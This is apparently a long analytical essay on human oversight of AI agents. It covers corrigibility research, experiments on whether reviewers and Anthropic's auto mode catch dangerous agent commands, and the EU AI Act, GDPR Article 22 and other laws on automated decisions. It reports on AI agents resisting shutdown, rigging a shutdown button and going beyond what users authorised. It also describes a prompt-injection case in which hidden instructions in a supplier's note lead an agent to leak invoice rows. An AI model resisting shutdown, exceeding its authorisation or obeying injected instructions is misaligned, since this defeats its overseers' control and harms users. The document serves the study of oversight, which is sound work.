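### Corrigibility

In all these models the agent defers because it expects to do better that way. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already set a more demanding aim. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers, even when its own goals give it reason to resist. Such an agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

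They doubted that uncertainty about goals would make an agent accept being stopped. They give the example of an agent told to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would study the question, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off. Like Carey's faulty agent, it is uncertain only within a mistaken view of what matters.

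Building a corrigible agent proved difficult even in theory. If the agent's reward for shutting down is too low, it has a reason to stop people pressing the shutdown button, and if the reward is too high, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues examined a method that values a shutdown at exactly what the agent expects to get if nobody presses the button, and found that it fails in other ways. The agent won't give up even the smallest amount of reward to make sure that the machines it builds also obey shutdown commands. It also has an incentive to rig the button. Suppose a coin toss will bring it a reward of 10 for heads and nothing for tails. The agent gains by building an arm that presses the button on tails, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads, and so the method values a shutdown at 10. The researchers knew of no design that met all their requirements.

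*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes how to build an agent that is corrigible but not submissive as an unsolved problem. In the Hugging Face attack, the agent that resumed when another agent posted "GO" deferred to something that had no authority over it.

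Freedman and Gleave question whether anyone would want strict corrigibility at home or at work. A household robot that asked whether to shut down before picking up each mug would be safe but useless. An agent that asks only when it has real doubts is more practical, provided it has doubts when it should.

### Agents that come out of training

The off-switch game doesn't show that today's agents reason this way. The robot in the game assigns explicit probabilities to what people might want and picks the option with the highest expected value. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and its developers can't assume that it makes such a calculation when someone tells it to stop. *The Oversight Game* (2025) replaces this calculation with an agent that learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this newer model, but in the newer model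 the agent's willingness to ask comes from the rewards rather than from doubt about what people want.

Training can also make an agent less willing to accept being stopped. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that an agent is useful for long projects only if it persists through setbacks, and that it may treat an order to stop as one more setback. This would fit a report by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), that incomplete tasks cause some leading language models to resist shutdown.

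Whatever goes on inside the agent, asking is still worth 7 to the lender and letting the agent pay without asking is worth 1, so the lender can have the harness hold the payment until the officer answers. The agent's willingness to wait matters most when it can get around the harness.

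## Whether reviewers catch the harmful actions they are shown

Holding a payment until the officer answers protects the lender only if the officer is more likely to refuse a harmful payment than a harmless one. In 2026 several researchers tested this kind of review by showing people harmful or unwanted actions and counting how many they refused. The share refused ranged from about one in seven to about three in four.

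### One dangerous command in a long session

The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user answering the prompts.

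A research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

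Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Based on the break-even figures used earlier, a reviewer who catches 17% is worth paying for if a harmful action would cost more than about $14,700. At 5%, the threshold rises to about $50,000.

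Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and it published the result while making that product the default. With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubt is whether the testers behaved as they would at work. They had no real project to lose, and a developer whose live database was at risk might read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful commands look ordinary. Both should have made it easier to catch than a real one. The result is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but it can't reliably predict how often a particular group of developers would catch a harmful command.

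The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Tiredness could explain it, but testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one arrived may just have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to make the swap.

Anthropic also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in the experiment, so a check that blocked nearly everything would look excellent. Auto mode is unlikely to have succeeded that way, because an earlier version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. Employees had refused some of those 52 actions, so people do catch some of these actions in real work. Anthropic wrote then that for someone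 who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode was "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

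### Evidence from ordinary use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which suspects that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate can't show this by itself, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly all prompts if few commands were harmful. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer who blocked every harmful command and no others would approve 99.9% of them.

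The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything an agent shows them. But they may reject a plan just because they want the work done another way. A plan also arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms of what the user asked for, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work to show a single command.

Many users have changed their settings to skip some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules allow nearly as much, for example by letting any Python program run. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether, so a reviewer catches nothing in them. If harmful actions were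 spread evenly across sessions, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw would stop only about 10% of the total.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. These reports can't show how often reviewers prevented damage, but they do confirm that people outside the laboratory turn off approval prompts and lose files.

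Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

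These users were not randomly assigned to auto mode or manual approval. A developer working on a live database may keep manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would raise the rate of harm in the manual group even if human reviewers were better at catching harmful actions. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm falls even if auto mode prevents no additional harm. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that auto mode prevents more harm. It is better evidence that seriously harmful actions get through in sessions where a person approves the commands.

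### Why people approve harmful actions

One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. At a checkpoint the agent has already chosen the action, and the reviewer has to find a reason against it. Mitchell and colleagues add a related bias called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An officer who reads "approve, income £4,200 a month" and then opens the payslip will tend to look for £4,200 on it.

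Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, would explain why Anthropic's testers got worse during a session. It can't explain most of their misses, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Showing reviewers fewer prompts might keep the share of dangerous commands they catch closer to the early 17% than to the later 5%, but raising it above 17% would require some other change.

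Part of the remaining problem is that harmful actions are rare. A reviewer who has approved 40 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful and reading each command properly takes 15 seconds. The reviewer would then read for a little over four hours, on average, to find one harmful command. Few developers would do that in the middle of a project, and when they skim a command and approve it, it will almost always be harmless.

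Psychologists often distinguish quick, habitual judgement from slow, deliberate analysis. Mitchell and colleagues argue that routine approvals encourage quick judgement and that people don't easily switch between the two mid-task. The rare dangerous prompt looks like the others, so the reviewer has no cue to slow down.

Sometimes reading a prompt slowly would not help a reviewer catch a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewer lacks epistemic access, because the prompt does not show that code.

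These difficulties predate AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge described them in 1983 as the "ironies of automation", as Mitchell and colleagues recount. The more an automated system does by itself, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, which leaves the operator least prepared when the system needs help. Suppose the lender's officer used to read 30 payslips a day, but the agent now handles the ordinary ones and passes on only two strange ones a week. The officer has to judge those two while out of practice at reading any payslips.

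### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need domain knowledge, critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. All three depend on practice, and using an agent removes chances to practise. The person then relies more on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation, misses more errors and hands over more of the work. New staff may be worst affected, because they might never acquire the skills that experienced staff are losing.

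The evidence that overseeing AI erodes reviewers' skills is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link long use of automated systems to weaker skills and less vigilance, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with code they must review. Much of this evidence is about people who use AI to do a task, and an overseer who reads the agent's work closely may lose less skill. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because a decline within one session could disappear after a night's sleep, and the claim is about skills lost over months. Testing it would require following the same reviewers for months, with a comparison group that keeps doing the work by hand.

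One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions partway through a running plan. They also think agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Authorising an agent's actions is harder than evaluating search results, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt, and pilots and plant operators train for similar supervisory work.

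Others think clearer explanations and better logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that an explanation helps only a reviewer with the skill and energy to check it, and that a wrong explanation can anchor the reviewer's judgment. Better displays also can't shorten a reviewer's shift or match reviewers to work they understand.

The broadest objection is that well-designed agents will eventually need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training agents on people's approvals could make matters worse if the reviewers are tired. The objection also doesn't help a lender deciding how to check payments this year, because its current agent misreads payslips.

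If the thesis is right, a catch rate measured when an agent arrives will be higher than the rate a year later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between kinds of work. They also propose that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, which would keep the officer from anchoring on the £4,200 figure. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

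### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 usage study that experienced users move from approving every action towards overseeing the agent by watching and interrupting it. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

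Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy and a sign of active monitoring. Some people who approve nearly everything in advance are certainly still paying attention, since they interrupt. But more interruptions don't show that they detect more harmful actions.

Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once that person turns on automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting the agent, so interruptions would rise even if they noticed the same number of problems as before. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

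Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason for interrupting. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, though some corrections may have prevented harm.

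Calculating a catch rate also requires a count of the harmful actions that nobody stopped, which the study doesn't provide. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching every harmful action or none. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less because the agent needed less help, so a rise or fall in interventions is a poor measure of vigilance.

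Watching has an obvious advantage when mistakes develop slowly, as when an agent spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program. It protects much less against a single irreversible step such as the £8,000 payment, so the lender still needs a checkpoint there at which the officer reads what is on the screen.

### Displays that help reviewers, and displays that reassure them

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three attempts to find such a display. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's mistakes were mostly wrong answers rather than harmful actions, but the reviewers still had to find an error in a long record.

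In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the existing display, which lists the agent's steps and summarises them. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price when it couldn't find it. Three of the six affected participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

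The second study tested three ways of summarizing finished tasks. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one of them out badly.

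The final study combined the most promising ideas and compared the result with the old display. Each participant used both displays and judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong. When they correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

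When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. The study had only 12 participants, so these numbers are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the difference barely excludes zero. The result should still worry designers. If the researchers had asked only about speed and confidence, the new display would have seemed a clear success.

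The catch rate was higher in a later experiment. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look acceptable until the reviewer knows what came before. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and it then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The lender's misread payslip also leads to a request that looks acceptable on its own.

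Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four displays, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
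| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The last display showed, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instructions. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving reviewers more information (the exact details, the original instructions and the log). After adjustment, the consequence display cut approvals of malicious requests by a further 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so arranging the facts may have added nothing. Where the violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each display.

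The extra caution also led people to refuse more harmless requests. Using the earlier figures of one harmful action in a thousand and $50 lost for each harmless action refused, switching from the short description to the consequence display costs about $2.90 per action in extra false stops, before counting the extra reading time. The switch saves money only if a harmful action would cost more than about $9,500. The lender should probably use such a display only for large payments.

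The display also needs accurate information about the agent's earlier steps. The researchers supplied this information in the experiment, but in actual use an automated monitor would have to trace each file and record. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a summary that omits it. Hossain and colleagues want a further experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to see whether reviewers would notice the errors.

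*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) changed when reviewers decide, whereas both studies above changed what reviewers see. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

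Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven harmful actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Not every miss was a failure of attention, since nearly all of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a reasonable person might welcome. Excluding the phone call, they blocked about 68% of the harmful actions.

In a second group, a model approved eight necessary actions by itself and passed the remaining ten actions to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked 53.9% of the overstepping actions. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful here, though 18 prompts are too few to test the fatigue that Anthropic reported after 50.

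A third group wrote rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they saw. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of overstepping actions. The experiment doesn't explain why people who wrote rules approved more, and Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment. The group still reported feeling as much in control as the other two.

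People in these experiments did far better than Anthropic's testers, even with the plainest prompts, but their situation was much easier. Bad actions made up half of the requests in one experiment and 7 of 18 in the other, whereas the testers faced a single bad command in a whole coding session. The volunteers and Yan's participants also only had to review, while the testers were trying to write software. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor mattered, but the rarity of harmful actions and the distraction of other work would both lower the catch rate in ordinary work, where a reviewer might see one harmful action in a thousand. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often they occur.

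A lender can measure its officers' catch rate, which it can't take from experiments on coders and volunteers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer finds them, which is essentially what Anthropic's vendor did. The lender could add invented applications with misread payslips to the officers' queue, with the payment step disconnected. If officers catch about half the errors, 100 such applications would be enough to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might keep officers more alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever it measures. If every planted error is a misread bonus, officers will learn to check bonuses and may pay less attention to the account number.

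## What the law requires and why

If a test with planted errors showed that the lender's officers miss half of all misread payslips, the lender might prefer to end the reviews and spend the money on automated checks, but the law may not allow it. A legal duty to involve a person still applies when that person misses many errors, and a lender that ignores the duty risks a fine. That risk gives the lender a reason to keep the officers, but it doesn't show that lawmakers were right to impose the duty. Lawmakers need a separate reason, such as evidence that human review protects applicants, or an argument that lenders owe applicants a person's attention regardless of what it achieves.

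### The AI Act's oversight rules

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission put these at 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that assesses loan applicants in the EU will normally count as high-risk. The lender in this example pays in pounds, so we assume it also lends in Ireland, where the Act applies.

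Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, states the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

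- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Much of Article 14's list matches the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. The power to override and stop the system is causal power, and understanding the system is part of epistemic access. But the list doesn't cover fitting intentions, another of their conditions, so an officer whose bonus depends on closing loans could have every ability Article 14 mentions without having fitting intentions.

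The list also doesn't require anyone to approve an action before it takes effect. A human on the loop who can watch, override and stop the agent might satisfy its wording, if the risks are low enough for that to be proportionate. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

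A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently confirms half of all false matches, both will confirm a quarter of them. But if the same blurred photograph misleads both, the second reviewer adds little. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In police work, a false match can lead to someone being detained.

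Deployers have duties of their own under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law, but the article has no equivalent provision for the duty to appoint competent overseers.

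Firms asked to document that appointment often produce an organisational chart, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The chart shows whom the loan officer reports to, but not whether she can read a foreign payslip or whether a payment stops when she refuses it.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they find its division of duties lopsided. The provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, must make overseers aware of automation bias. Yet the bias arises while overseers work for the deployer, who controls their workload, training and working conditions. A provider could claim to have complied by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual.

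Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes of the bias. If they are right, a lender that gives one officer 400 payments to approve before five o'clock can't defend itself by citing the manual. The Act doesn't say this explicitly, and a court could read it more narrowly.

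Pressure to prevent automation bias might also make reviewers too suspicious. A provider worried about its duty could design the agent to express doubt about everything, which would raise the false-stop rate. The lender would lose good loans and creditworthy applicants would go without money, but the provider wouldn't bear those losses. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only automation bias, the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as machines don't end up making the decisions.

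### When the rules start to apply

None of these duties applies to the lender yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to leave time for technical standards (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Systems that are high-risk because of their use, including credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems used as safety components in products covered by EU product rules must comply from 2 August 2028.

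A system already in service on the date the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore launch its agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it did not significantly change the design. Relying on this would be unwise, since companies often replace the models inside their agents and a new model might well count as a significant change.

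A provider can also avoid the high-risk classification for a listed system by judging, before launch, that the system meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a preparatory task. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here, because an officer may rely too much on a system that is only meant to support her, and no authority checks the provider's judgement in advance. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would narrow the gap. According to Mayer Brown, a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" under the guidelines, while directing a person to relevant data can be preparatory. An agent that marks a file "approve" would then be high-risk, but one that only opens the payslip at the right page might not be.

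### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the lender now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

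The leading judgment on this right is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

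Article 22 applies when automated processing alone produces a decision with significant enough effects. SCHUFA's computers clearly produced the score, so the question was whether a probability could be a decision. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score is low. The CJEU held that calculating a score that plays such a determining role is already a decision under Article 22, even though a bank acts on it later.

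The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind OQ's score to her. The bank would have to, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody affected complains.

Under this reasoning, a nominal signature counts for very little. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the judgment as covering the whole process, not just who formally decides, so on their reading a decision can be automated even when the person responsible had real power to change it. Regulators had already taken a similar view of empty review. EU data protection authorities asked in 2018 for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK regulator wrote in 2020 that a human rubber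 stamp doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. Green (2022) quotes both in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

It is less clear how broadly the SCHUFA judgment applies. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how closely banks follow the scores. The case also concerned a score from an outside agency, whereas the lender's agent and its officer belong to the same organisation. The judgment does not specify how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive. A high rate of agreement alone does not show that nobody is checking, so the lender needs other evidence of what its officers do.

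Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a bill separate from the omnibus that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the bill would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left this change out. The text that the CJEU interpreted continues to apply unless the EU adopts an amendment.

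### One refused loan under both laws

Suppose a nurse in Dublin applies for €8,000. The agent mistakes her fortnightly pay for her monthly pay, so it counts only about half her income and recommends refusal. The officer confirms the refusal after three seconds.

The officer's click probably doesn't count as real involvement, so the lender needs one of the exceptions. It could have asked for the nurse's explicit consent. It could also argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but that will be hard to defend if officers decided such applications by hand a year ago. Under either exception, the nurse can ask for a person to review the decision. She can send in her payslips, and an officer with the authority to do so can correct the figure and reassess her.

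If the officer had read the payslip properly before refusing, the decision wouldn't have been solely automated and Article 22 wouldn't have given the nurse these rights. The lender can therefore comply either by having a person seriously consider each application, or by deciding automatically under an exception and keeping a person available for complaints. Review on request is cheaper because most people never ask for it, but Green objects to it for the same reason. It puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can ask or can't afford to pursue it, and correcting a decision can take a long time.

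From December 2027 the AI Act would also require the provider to give the lender the means to override the agent. The lender would have to appoint a trained officer with authority to reject the agent's recommendations, and it would have to tell the nurse that it had used AI. A lender could do most of this and still have an officer who confirms each refusal in three seconds. The EU's data protection bodies suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could ensure compliance with Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after SCHUFA such oversight might not ensure it, because a well-trained officer with a working override button may still leave the agent's assessment decisive.

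Article 22 doesn't cover most of what the agent does. Correcting an address or drafting a letter doesn't significantly affect anyone. Releasing the money is dangerous if the account number is wrong, but the lender has already decided to lend by then. Article 22 calls for a person during the assessment, and an officer who sees only the finished letter is too late to take a real part in it.

The lender should also check what data the agent reads, because bank statements can reveal a donation to a church or a payment to a fertility clinic, and the GDPR gives data about religion and health extra protection. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. The simplest option is to filter out those entries before the assessment.

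### Rules outside the EU

The lender's British customers come under UK law, which is now more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's version of Article 22 and generally allows significant automated decisions. Organisations must tell people about such a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps still counts as solely automated. If the nurse lived in Leeds, the lender could let the agent refuse her without her consent, as long as a person would reconsider on request.

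California's privacy regulations describe in more detail what the person must do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must give notice and in many cases let people opt out. The underlying privacy law exempts information already covered by federal financial privacy law, so these rules may not apply to much of the information a lender holds. In September 2026, California added a law against dismissing workers based on an AI decision alone.

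Singapore relies more on advice. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, its central bank and financial regulator, urges firms in its guidelines to apply controls in proportion to their risk, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB. The authority has also published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework with more detailed guidance on how to authorise AI agents' actions in finance, record them and escalate them to a person. In the United States, federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing the risks of models in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI from it, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) notes.

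| Rule | Force in October 2026 | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for credit | Competent overseers who can override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | Real involvement in the decision, or review on request under an exception |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding now | Review on request of solely automated decisions |
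| California privacy regulations | Binding, with compliance on automated decisions due by 1 January 2027 | Informed analysis and authority to change the decision, or notice and often an opt-out |
| California law on dismissals | Statute of September 2026 | A person's part in the decision to dismiss |
| Singapore's financial guidelines and SAFR | Advisory | Human review in proportion to risk |
| US guidance on model risk | Advisory, and excludes AI agents | Nothing for agents |

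The binding rules apply to decisions that seriously affect someone, and most let the organisation choose between involving a person beforehand and offering human review afterwards. None requires a person to approve each step an agent takes.

### Evidence that approval is more than nominal

A lender that relies on its officers' involvement needs to be able to prove that they were involved. In a working draft, Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and colleagues propose that financial firms do this by issuing a profile for each agent. The profile would state how autonomously the agent works, in what setting, with which permitted actions and under which controls. Each statement would have to be one that a test could disprove.

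One framework sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy, from T0, which can only read or suggest, to T4, which acts without approval at the time. At T2, a person approves every material action. For example, a loan agent pulls credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to a system. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

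Hsu and colleagues classify an agent as T3, whatever its settings are, if the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, so a firm can't claim T2 just by switching on approval prompts. They suggest checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals, and whether the screen names the specific record or account that the action will affect. They also recommend planting errors to measure how often reviewers catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues do.

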